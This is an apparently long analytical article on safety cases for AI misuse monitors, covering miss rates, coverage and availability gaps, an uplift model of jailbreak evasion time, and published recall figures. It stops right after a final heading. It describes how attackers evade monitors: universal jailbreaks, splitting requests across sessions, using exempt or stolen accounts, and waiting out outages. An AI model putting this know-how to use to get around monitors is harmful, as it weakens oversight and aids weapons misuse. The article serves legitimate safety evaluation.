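# How safety cases treat the failure probability of automated monitors that detect AI misuse

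## What a misuse safety case claims and how a monitor can fail

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal version to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and high-rise building followed. More recently, AI developers have adopted the idea. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will handle dangerous models.

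A misuse safety case deals with people who use a model to cause serious harm, such as by getting help with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. Much of the argument usually rests on automated monitors that catch such people. These monitors sometimes fail, and a safety case can include the probability of failure, put a bound on it, or leave it out.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The system is presumed unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. The example also includes an AI assistant that flags suspected violations to staff, and the effectiveness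 of safeguards is listed among the assumptions. That assumption does little harm there, because the example relies on the model being too weak to be dangerous, but it would be most of the argument in a safety case that depends on the monitor.

### Why the argument now rests on safeguards

The simplest misuse safety case is that the model cannot give meaningful help with the harm in question, whoever asks. This is called an inability argument, and developers support it with dangerous-capability evaluations. Since nobody can ethically test whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a weapon, evaluators use proxies, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, tasks for the model to carry out, or trials that compare people working with and without it. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat poor scores on these proxies as evidence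 of inability, and accept that the argument is no longer enough once a model reaches the capability threshold.

Several developers have reached that point. In 2025 multiple companies released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Those tests left some doubt about the danger, but by August 2026 Anthropic had stated in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its Fable 5 model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities that the person could not find anywhere else. In a risk estimate, uplift is the increase in expected harm from the AI system being available. A developer that has confirmed such a capability cannot make an inability case, as Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues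 note in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) before building a worked case on safeguards.

A developer can address misuse risk without monitors by withholding the model or restricting it to vetted users. It can also argue that society will cope with the new capability, for instance because defenders have hardened critical infrastructure. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* includes this last option. But a company that wants to sell a dangerous model to the general public needs effective safeguards.

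Training the model to refuse is one such safeguard, but it is probably not enough alone, because users get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat the training. Shah and colleagues doubt that training can make a model totally robust to jailbreaks. They point to image classifiers, where researchers have written over 9,000 papers in a decade without solving the equivalent problem. Monitors are therefore used as a further layer.

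To check the layers together, developers hire red teams, people who try to misuse the model under controlled conditions. Shah and colleagues call it naive to infer from a red team's failure that an outsider would also fail, because a real attacker may put in far more effort. They also concede that red teaming measures how hard the dangerous capability is to reach, and that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

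Feakins and colleagues, arguing from traditional safety engineering, make the broader criticism that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished model on the ground that testers found nothing wrong with it. The argument that an aircraft engine is safe to fly rests on engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests are only one step in it. The criticism applies fairly strongly to monitors, because their performance depends on things that happen after release, such as who currently has an exemption, whether the software is running, and how many people read the alerts.

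### What the monitors do

A misuse monitor is an automated system that reads requests, outputs or account histories and blocks or flags suspected misuse. Developers run these monitors at three points.

Real-time classifiers run while the user waits. Those in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) are language models that read inputs and outputs and block the answer if it contains information of concern. When a classifier is triggered on Fable 5, it sends the request to a model with less biological capability. Developers can reduce the compute needed by using a probe, a small network that reads the main model's internal activations. They can also run a monitor that uses little compute on everything and pass only the uncertain cases to one that uses more.

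Offline review works on stored records. It can use slower and stronger classifiers, since no customer is waiting for an answer, and it can compare one session with another. That second ability matters because an attacker can split a project into requests that each look harmless. In Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company argues that sophisticated misuse can spread across many sessions and accounts, so a developer who checks each interaction separately and then discards it will not detect the pattern. It therefore introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its monitoring product for business customers, keeps those records in the customer's own cloud storage, where Anthropic's software makes occasional 15-minute scans, as Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*,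 reported. (Anthropic calls each record of flagged activity in this product a "Safety Case", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), which is a different thing from a safety case in the sense used here.)

Account enforcement acts on the person. A developer can suspend or ban an account based on its history, or pass what it knows to the authorities. *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from cyberattacks and fraud to biological misuse. These cases show that investigation and enforcement sometimes work, but not how often, because nobody knows how many operations Anthropic missed.

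### Recall, miss rate, precision and false alarms

To measure a monitor, testers need a set of items they already know to be harmful or harmless. As an invented example, suppose they run 100,000 requests through a monitor and 100 of them are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 810 | 99,090 | 99,900 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

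Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that reach the monitor and get no flag. It equals one minus recall, so here it is 10%. A false alarm is a harmless item that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate here is about 0.8% of harmless requests, or 810 false alarms. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 out of 900, or 10%.

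Precision depends heavily on how rare misuse is. If only 10 of the 100,000 requests were harmful, the same monitor would catch 9 of them and still raise about 811 false alarms. Recall would be unchanged, but precision would drop to roughly 1%, so a reviewer would read about ninety alerts for each real case.

A developer can usually lower a monitor's miss rate by flagging more, but this causes more false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then retrained the classifier in August 2026 to let more harmless ones through. Retraining can lower both error rates at once, so fewer false alarms need not mean more misses. But Anthropic gave a figure for only one of them, reporting about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model. For harmful and dual-use research content, it wrote that the new classifier would still "generally trigger", but a safety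 case needs to state how often it fails to.

### Four ways to fail

A monitor's most familiar weakness is its miss rate, but an attacker can still get past a monitor with a miss rate of zero. Monitoring can fail at four points.

- Coverage is the share of relevant use that passes through the monitor at all. In 2025 Anthropic let some vetted users work without its real-time classifiers where their business required it. Its enterprise product leaves out several kinds of work, including batch results, uploaded files and the session data of managed agents, as Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, lists.
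- Availability is the share of time in which the monitor is running as designed. An availability of 99.9% sounds high and amounts to nearly nine hours a year without protection. A monitor that is switched on but has the wrong settings is also unavailable in this sense.
- Detection is recall under working conditions: the misuse reaches a running monitor, and the monitor either flags it or does not.
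- Response is what happens after the flag. When a classifier blocks an answer the response is immediate, at least for that request. When the flag goes into a queue, somebody has to read it, believe it and act before the attacker has finished.

Some monitor failures can be classed as either coverage or availability failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on some contractor traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A safety case could treat this as a gap in coverage or as an eleven-month outage, as long as the calculation includes it exactly once.

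Whether a response is fast enough depends on how long the attack takes. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers against a new jailbreak within 1 to 10 days, and that deeper flaws might take weeks to months to fix. According to Abdullahi, customers of the enterprise product have seven calendar days to review a flagged case and respond. A week is probably tolerable against a weapons project that takes months, but useless against an attacker who needs one evening of answers. In its 2025 analysis, Anthropic focused on projects that need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It provisionally set aside projects that do not involve sustained use of the model, but acknowledged that it could not be confident how likely those were.

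The four factors combine by multiplication:

working probability = c × a × d × s

Here c is the probability that an attacker's project passes through the monitor, a the probability that the monitor is then running as designed, d the probability that it then flags the project, and s the probability that the response then stops the project in time. With illustrative values of 99% for coverage, 99.9% for availability, 90% for detection and 95% for response:

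0.99 × 0.999 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.846

Monitoring fails about 15% of the time, even though each factor in its probability of success is at least 90%. Detection contributes most to the failure rate, followed by response. If the developer built a perfect classifier and changed nothing else, monitoring would still fail about 6% of the time.

Each factor in those definitions is conditional on the ones before it, so a developer cannot simply multiply four averages measured in different settings. If staff practise their response on blatant test cases, but real attackers produce faint signals that a tired analyst dismisses, the measured s will be too high for those attackers. Measured availability will also be too high for an attacker who can notice an outage and wait for the next one.

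Subtracting the formula's result from one gives the campaign failure probability, the chance that monitoring fails to stop an attacker's whole project rather than a single request. The closest term in other engineering fields is probability of failure on demand. Test results are usually reported per request, and converting them to a campaign failure probability depends on whether misses are independent. If they were, an attacker who needed ten answers from a monitor with a 10% miss rate would get all ten past it once in ten billion attempts. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that gets a safeguarded model to answer nearly any harmful request in a domain, may get all ten through as easily as one. A safety case therefore can't use a 90% recall per request as the value of d without justifying the conversion.

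### Coverage as attackers meet it

Coverage is the factor that a developer can most easily get wrong with accurate data. Logs will show what share of all traffic the monitor reads. The formula needs the share of attackers' projects that pass through it, and attackers do not choose their routes the way ordinary customers do. If w is the share of projects that take a given route into the model, and m the share of projects on that route that the monitor covers, then

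c = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

summed over all the routes. Say that 1% of traffic is exempt. If attackers are spread like everyone else, c is 0.99 and the example above stands. If one attacker in ten finds a way into the exempt part, c falls to 0.90 and the failure probability rises to about 23%. If half of them do, it is about 57%. The traffic statistics are identical in all three cases.

Attackers have reason to look for such a route, and stealing credentials is an obvious way to gain access to it. Anthropic has seen misuse involving enterprise customers' stolen credentials. In 2025 it was paying outside firms to watch for markets in leaked access keys, particularly those from organisations with exemptions. The company considered abuse of the exemptions unlikely given its safeguards, and it may be right, since it vets those organisations by hand. But "unlikely" is a judgement about w, and the share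 of total traffic that the classifiers read is not evidence for it.

Anthropic wrote in 2025 that confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe were not feasible, and adopted a largely qualitative standard of identifying the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them. That is reasonable for the overall risk, because nobody has good statistics on how many people attempt catastrophic attacks. But a monitor's failure probability is a narrower quantity, and a developer can gather evidence on each part of it from an audit of access routes, uptime logs, red-team tests and timed drills. It is therefore fair to ask whether any published estimate of misuse risk includes this probability, and what evidence supports it.

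## A worked safety case that counts monitor failure as time lost by the attacker

Clymer and colleagues wrote their safety case to show how a developer could turn a test of its safeguards into an estimate of harm. Monitor failure is central to the estimate, but they express it as the time attackers need to get past the monitor, not as a probability. They assume that attackers who keep trying will succeed. The lower the monitor's miss rate, the longer this takes. If it takes longer than most attackers will tolerate, they give up and the risk falls.

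The safety case follows the five steps of the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, lists them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether this is enough. Clymer and colleagues fill in the steps for an imaginary developer whose assistant, without safeguards, would give real help with some kind of large-scale harm. The paper doesn't specify the type of harm, although some of its evidence mentions pathogens. The developer wants to show that the expected harm stays below a threshold, which might be set in deaths per year or in money.

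### The attackers and the safeguards

The attackers in this safety case are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An "attempt" is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks. The calculation excludes experts, well-funded groups and quick attacks, so the developer has to argue separately that the assistant does not add much risk through them.

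The imaginary developer has trained its assistant to refuse dangerous requests. One classifier checks every request, and another checks every answer along with its request. Both can block content immediately, and they log what they block. If a user keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer temporarily suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans the account. In the worst cases, a human reviews the log and reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account after a ban.

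The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and it buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay. Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has learned of. The paper calls this retraining vulnerability patching.

### Measuring the cost of evasion

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the attacker's project. They keep the set from the staff who build the safeguards, so nobody can tune the safeguards to the test. If the real requests are too dangerous to show a red team, the experts can substitute safer ones, but then the developer has to show that it trained the safeguards to block the substitutes as thoroughly as the real ones.

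The red team then tries to get the requests answered. Some members are contractors hired for their skill at evading safeguards, and others are outsiders in a bug bounty programme. Contractors earn a bonus for raising the measured risk, and bounty hunters earn money only when they succeed. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, because shareholders gain from a release. Red-teamers may start with the easiest requests, reword them or split them into parts, search the internet for known jailbreaks, or buy one.

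Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as useful as the answer from the assistant without safeguards. Red-teamers see their score and can try again five minutes later. A real attacker has no such grader and may lose weeks by acting on a wrong answer, so the test makes evasion look easier than it would be. Most of the design choices are likewise what the paper calls conservative, meaning that any error should overstate the risk.

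The developer tests the effect of account bans separately. If it banned its red-teamers during the main test, they would spend their hours opening new accounts and find fewer jailbreaks, so it lets them keep their accounts. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Some ways of doing this are illegal, so experts estimate the effect of methods the team cannot try. As an invented example, suppose a red-teamer needs 40 hours to get 20 answers and would have lost four accounts in the process. If a new account takes five days to obtain, the evasion time is 40 hours plus 20 days.

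Each red-teamer's results produce a safeguard evasion cost curve, which relates the time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled. If a red-teamer needs a new trick for every request, the total time climbs steadily. With a universal jailbreak, the first answer may take days and the rest almost no extra time, so the total soon levels off. The developer combines the individual curves and extrapolates beyond the length of the test. Extrapolating involves guesswork, and the paper recommends continuous testing partly to reduce the need for it.

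### From lost time to expected harm

The uplift model converts the curve into a risk estimate. It calculates the yearly risk in a given situation as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

with the integral running over all times t from zero upwards. The symbols are:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year (not availability, as in the four-factor formula);
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt;
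- f(t), the probability density of T, the time that a novice is willing to put into an attempt;
- p(t), the probability that an attempt succeeds if the novice puts in time t.

The integral is the average chance of success over novices with different amounts of patience. Multiplying it by the number of attempts and the damage from each success gives the expected damage per year.

There are three versions of p(t). The first, p_none, applies when nobody has the assistant, p_pre when novices have it without safeguards, and p_post when they have it with safeguards. Putting each into the formula gives R_none, R_pre and R_post. The uplift from releasing the safeguarded assistant is

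U = R_post − R_none

Threat experts estimate a, D, f and p_none from their own judgement, and p_pre and the request rate Q with the help of dangerous-capability tests. The red team's results enter only into p_post, through the rule

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests the novice has had answered so far, Q is the number of requests per day a novice would make of an assistant without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time, in days, needed to evade the safeguards for those r requests. A novice reaches request r after r/Q days without safeguards, and safeguards delay this by E(r) days without changing the novice's chance of success at that point.

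The formula for R_none in the paper's 23 May 2025 version has a misprint. It contains p_pre where the definitions require p_none. As printed, the formula would compare the safeguarded assistant with an unsafeguarded one, so any assistant with working safeguards would appear to make the world safer.

For a worked example with invented numbers, take a project that needs 60 requests. At 2 requests a day, a novice with an unsafeguarded assistant finishes in 30 days. Suppose that evasion adds 90 days, so that E(60) = 90. The rule then gives p_post(120) = p_pre(30), meaning that the novice now needs 120 days to get equally far. Suppose also that patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. The share of novices who last at least t days is then e^(−t/60), so

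- without safeguards, e^(−30/60) = 61% last long enough;
- with safeguards, e^(−120/60) = 14% last long enough.

If everyone who finishes has the same chance of success and nobody who stops early succeeds, the safeguards cut the risk by 78%. They cut uplift by more. If the project would take 180 days without AI and 5% of novices would keep going that long, the unsafeguarded assistant raises the share who finish by about 56 percentage points, and the safeguarded one by about 9. If evasion added more than 150 days, novices with the assistant would be slower than novices without it, and the formula would give a negative uplift. Real attackers would stop using the assistant in that case, so a developer should treat a negative result as zero.

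These figures depend heavily on attackers' patience, for which the developer has only expert opinion. If attackers persisted for a year on average instead of 60 days, 92% would last long enough without safeguards and 72% with them, so the same 90 days of delay would cut the risk by only 22%. People who attempt mass murder may well be unusually persistent, so the patience estimate probably deserves as much scrutiny as the red team's results.

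The model treats evasion time, E(r), as a random variable because some people need much less time than others. A developer who replaces it with its average can underestimate the risk. Suppose that half the novices in the example lose no time, because somebody gives them a jailbreak, and the other half lose 180 days. The average is still 90 days, but 32% last long enough, more than twice as many as before.

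### Evasion times in real tests

Tests of real systems have measured how long evasion takes, though none measured quite what E(r) requires. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked across biological misuse requests. On the second, the expert needed over 7 hours and had to develop a new universal jailbreak. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

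That is a fortyfold improvement, but seven hours is a short delay in the uplift model. If the seven hours count as one day and the jailbreak keeps working, the novice in the example finishes in 31 days instead of 30, and the share of novices who last long enough falls from 61% to 60%.

The real delay could be much longer. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop such an attack, although this wouldn't add any delay once an expert has published one. Patching could also lengthen the delay by forcing attackers to start again. If the developer patched the jailbreak every day, and the novice needed another day to replace it, the project would take 60 days and 37% of novices would last that long. Nearly all of the protection would then come from the patches rather than the effort of finding the first jailbreak.

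Xander Davies, who co-wrote the safety case, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) and describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. A developer therefore needs a separate curve for each pathway to harm, such as biological misuse or cyberattacks.

Attackers can also spend money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, priced attacks in dollars. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. This is a much better result, but it does not rule out a jailbreak within the $30,000 that a novice in the safety case may have. The uplift model counts only time, so a developer would have to convert these prices into days before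 using them.

### When a universal jailbreak appears

A red team's curve describes the safeguards during the test. After release, far more people look for jailbreaks, including many who intend no harm, and one of them may publish a method that novices can copy. The imaginary developer therefore follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold, and it keeps the red team working throughout the deployment. If the estimate is heading over the threshold, it corrects the deployment within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. The paper calls the month a grace period and says its length is arbitrary.

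Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether responding within a month is fast enough. Novices begin attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless for all of them. From then on, each novice's chance of success grows as fast as it would without safeguards, starting from the level already reached. They run the simulation many times and average the yearly risk. With the paper's example parameters, the risk stabilizes many months after release, rises when the jailbreak appears, and passes the threshold three months later, so a one-month response is fast enough in that case.

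The printed pseudo-code seems to count the progress made before the jailbreak twice. If the real program does the same, it overstates the later risk, and the true delay would be longer than three months. The simulation could also understate that risk, because it assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, whereas a well-publicised method could prompt more people to try.

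The three-month figure depends on the parameters. If the evasion time in the 60-request example is spread evenly over the project, novices work at a quarter of full speed before the jailbreak and at full speed after it. Among the attempts that end on a given day, the share that got far enough nearly doubles within two weeks of the jailbreak, from 14% to 27%, and reaches 61% after 30 days. If the threshold were twice the safeguarded risk, a developer who took a month to respond would be about two weeks late. The paper similarly considers a month too slow for attacks that take only a few days.

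Under the safety case, the developer must also make a correction within one month of *identifying* the risk, whereas the three months in the simulation run from the day the jailbreak appears. In the paper's example, this leaves the developer two months to notice the jailbreak. According to a footnote, the month should cover both noticing and fixing the problem, but the claim in the safety case covers only fixing it.

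The paper gives no probability that the developer notices in time. The red team would probably find a jailbreak that circulates on social media or black markets, because its members search there, but it might never find one that a single attacker keeps private. A private jailbreak would raise the average risk much less than the simulated one, because it speeds up only its owner, while the simulation gives the jailbreak to every novice at once. However, one attacker may be enough if the harm is a pandemic.

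### Failures that rest on claims without a probability

The safety case arranges all this evidence as a tree of claims, in which the lower claims support the ones above them.

| Claim | Content | Support in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant does not raise risk in a class of harms above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 |
| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along one pathway | Experts' reading of capability tests |
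| C2 | With safeguards and policies in place, risk through that pathway stays below the threshold | C2.1 to C2.3 |
| C2.1 | The developer corrects the deployment within a month of identifying the risk | The three policies |
| C2.2 | The evaluations give a cautious bound on the risk one month ahead | Red team, ban test, uplift model, simulation and expert judgement |
| C2.3 | That bound is currently below the threshold | The result of the calculation |
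| C3 | Safeguards stay in place, or improve, for the whole deployment | The policies, and a judgement that outsiders are unlikely to remove them |

The evasion curve under C2.2 includes the misses that the red team finds. When the classifiers miss a red-teamer's request, that person gets an answer sooner and loses fewer accounts, so the measured evasion time falls. The developer does not need a separate miss rate, and it does not have to assume that misses are independent, because the curve of a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak already includes the repeated misses. This is an advantage over multiplying recall figures for single requests.

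In deployment, the developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours, but a red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of test requests before the first patch. During the test, the developer therefore also patches after every three fulfilled requests. The paper considers this fair because a novice would gain nothing from more than three answers a day. But the developer knows about every success in the test because red-teamers submit their answers for grading, while in deployment it can patch only what its classifiers catch or somebody reports. The paper does not say whether patches during the test are limited to jailbreaks that the developer would have discovered in deployment. If there is no such limit, the curve includes the first miss but assumes that the developer always finds out about it.

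Coverage and availability depend on C3. Red-teamers attack the assistant with its safeguards on, so their curves don't reflect outages, wrong settings or customer exemptions. The evidence for C3 is the developer's own policies and the statement that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. This evidence addresses sabotage but not the developer's own mistakes, such as the eleven months in which Anthropic's classifiers did not run on some contractor traffic.

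Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, expressed a similar doubt about real developers. Some companies' protections against misuse seemed adequate when enabled, but it was unclear whether they were always enabled. The example safety case treats C3 as either true or false, but a developer could use its uptime records to estimate how often C3 fails and weight the risks with and without safeguards accordingly. C2.1 has the same weakness, though the paper recommends that developers practise their response before release, and timed drills would give some evidence for C2.1.

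### The paper's defence of a simple model

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six assumptions behind it, and write that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative:

1. A novice needs at least two weeks to succeed.
2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
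4. The assistant affects risk only through the time that an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards.
6. Novices want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more.

The independence assumption matters least, because the expected damage is the same whether successes come singly or together. The last three assumptions are harder to defend. The formula uses the same a and D with and without the assistant, but an assistant might tempt more people to try or make a success more deadly. Attackers might use the assistant only where evasion is easy and look up the rest elsewhere, which would take them less time than E(r) implies. A novice with a working jailbreak could also ask many of the 60 questions in one day and save the answers before the next patch, though some questions only arise from problems in the laboratory. The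 only evidence the safety case gives that its assumptions are conservative is "expert assessment".

The paper also identifies where its method does not apply. If a class of harm can be caused in many ways, the developer will struggle to write a representative set of requests. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or can act within days, the developer probably cannot respond in time, and the paper leaves this problem to future work. The AI Security Institute expects other developers to need different threat models, and in some cases stricter thresholds.

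Clymer and colleagues warn that an evaluation with too many pessimistic choices may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no good reason. Their appendix suggests ways to relax some of these choices, such as having red-teamers make requests in the order that a real project would require, but each one takes more work on the threat model.

Their main defence is that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, provided that developers are cautious with results that are sensitive to the model's details. This is convincing when a developer compares two sets of safeguards, because the number of attempts and the damage per success cancel out, and the ratio between the two risks depends only on time and patience. It is less convincing for C2.3, which compares an absolute level of risk with a threshold. If the expected number of attempts is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the level of risk,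 and no red-team result can correct the error.

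## Miss rates measured in tests of monitors

The time a red team needs is an indirect measure of a monitor, because it also depends on the attackers' skill. A developer can measure the miss rate more directly by running the monitor on labelled conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) contains an early and fairly detailed set of such measurements. It is the safety document OpenAI published with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run code for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the agent as if it could and added a two-stage monitor.

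### The ChatGPT agent tests

A fast topical classifier flags content about biology and passes it to a reasoning monitor, a language model that places the content in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats and determines whether the user may see it. The system scanned all of the agent's traffic, checking each turn at several points, including the user's message, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

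OpenAI tested the two stages separately. It tested the topical classifier on data resembling production traffic, with synthetic labels (presumably assigned by another model) marking each item as biology or not. It chose a threshold to give a recall of at least 0.95, and reported a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high and low risk. Biology experts labelled these by hand. The monitor's recall was 0.838 and its precision was 0.647.

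The reasoning monitor missed about 16% of the harmful items in its test. It would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary harmful requests, but a determined attacker does not send those, so the miss rate on hard cases is arguably closer to what a safety case needs.

The monitor blocks a dangerous answer only if the topical classifier passes it on and the reasoning monitor then recognises it. Multiplying the two recall figures gives

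0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

or about one miss in five. This product is only illustrative, because the two figures come from different test sets. The 0.960 is recall for biology in general, most of which is harmless, and an attacker's request may be harder to recognise as biology than a student's. If OpenAI had measured both figures on the same harmful items, the combined recall would have to lie between 0.798, if no item fooled both stages, and 0.838, if every item that fooled the classifier also fooled the reasoning monitor. So the mismatch between the test sets matters far more here than any correlation between the stages. The product also leaves out the repeated scans within a turn, which would raise recall if they catch different things.

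OpenAI listed "system reliability" above 99.9% for both stages. The table does not define the term, but it probably means availability. If so, downtime adds at most about 0.2 percentage points to the failure probability, far less than the misses do. But such a figure covers only outages the developer knows about, not a monitor that someone has switched off by mistake.

OpenAI also tested its response to flags by sending red-team traffic through its enforcement process for two days. Every active red-teamer ended up in the queue for high-risk human review, and staff then banned their accounts. Unlike a recall figure, this exercise covered the whole path from flag to ban. OpenAI didn't report how many accounts were involved or how long the bans took, so the result is hard to convert into a probability that the response comes in time.

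The red-team results are even harder to convert into a miss rate, because the red-teamers chose what to submit and nobody reported how many attempts they had made. Sixteen people with doctorates relevant to biosafety sent in 179 submissions, of which 16 (9%) scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI patched these or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. Separately, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but they show that a monitor can have respectable recall on a fixed test set and still be vulnerable to an attack that works for nearly any request.

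### Recall figures from 2026

Developers do not always publish figures like these. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes a similar two-stage monitor for cybersecurity but does not give its recall. The card's scores for the model's own refusals, such as 97.8% safe responses on a set of production data, measure a different safeguard.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) gives recall figures for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI drew the test items from borderline or plausibly dangerous production traffic, conversations its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour it had not seen in production. Subject experts and OpenAI staff checked the examples. The figures cover both stages working together, so they avoid the problem of multiplying results from different test sets.

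The monitor checks both prompts and generations, meaning the model's outputs, and OpenAI gave a recall for each along with an overall figure. The section with these results gives no sample size or precision and does not define "overall". But the overall figure is higher than both of the others, so it cannot be an average of them. It probably counts a conversation as caught if the monitor flags either the prompt or the generation. On that reading, and if all three figures come from the same conversations, they also show how far the misses overlap:

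| | Prompt | Generation | Overall, if misses were independent | Overall, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 94.9% | 80.6% |

The monitor missed 19.4% of the cybersecurity conversations. It would have missed only about 5% if the prompt check and the generation check missed conversations independently. Adding the prompt check to the generation check raised recall by just 0.8 percentage points, so the prompt check caught about 4% of the conversations that the generation check missed, compared with 75% of all the conversations in the test. Conversations that are hard to recognise from their output are apparently hard to recognise from their prompts too.

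The monitors may well have improved between the illustrative 80% for ChatGPT agent and the 94.8% for biology, but the test sets also changed, so the two figures alone don't establish an improvement. OpenAI also wrote that the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models. That increase could reflect fewer misses, more false alarms, or more attempted misuse.

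An outside test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gives a less favourable picture of the same model. SecureBio keeps its own list of requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of these requests and GPT-6 Astra, in its safeguarded configuration, refused 82.9%. The share of harmless requests that got an answer fell from 99% to 95.3%. Misses therefore fell by 16.7 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 3.7 points.

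SecureBio counted both full blocks and answers that avoided the substance of the request as refusals, so the model's own refusals raised the score. GPT-5.6 Sol still let through about a third of SecureBio's harmful requests, while its monitor missed about a twentieth of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right, because SecureBio probably draws the line between harmful and harmless in a different place. It also noted that the answers it did not count as refusals vary in risk. But a safety case that quotes the 94.8% should explain why OpenAI's list is the right one for the harm in question.

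### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report relied on the company's qualitative standard of having obstacles on the most likely paths to harm. Its 2026 account of the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 gives much more detail about what the classifiers should block, but no recall or miss rate.

The account divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers are supposed to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. Anthropic also expects them to block high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits, until it is better able to give access only to people it trusts. The classifiers allow many low-risk dual-use requests but block a large fraction of them. Benign requests, such as fixing known bugs, should get through, apart from some false alarms.

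Anthropic blocks some requests in the low-risk and benign categories as what it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The larger margin is a good reason to think that Fable 5's miss rate is lower than it would be with a narrow one, but it is not a measurement of that rate. The margin covers requests that look slightly suspicious, and a skilled attacker tries to write requests that look entirely innocent and so fall outside it.

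Anthropic could report the share of requests that the classifiers block in each of the four categories. This would give a miss rate for prohibited and high-risk requests and a false alarm rate for benign ones. Anthropic may already have these numbers. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and withholds details that might help attackers, and Anthropic could have the same reason for not publishing them. But a single recall figure would help an attacker very little, and without one an outside reader cannot fill in the detection term of a risk estimate.

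### How much a test can establish

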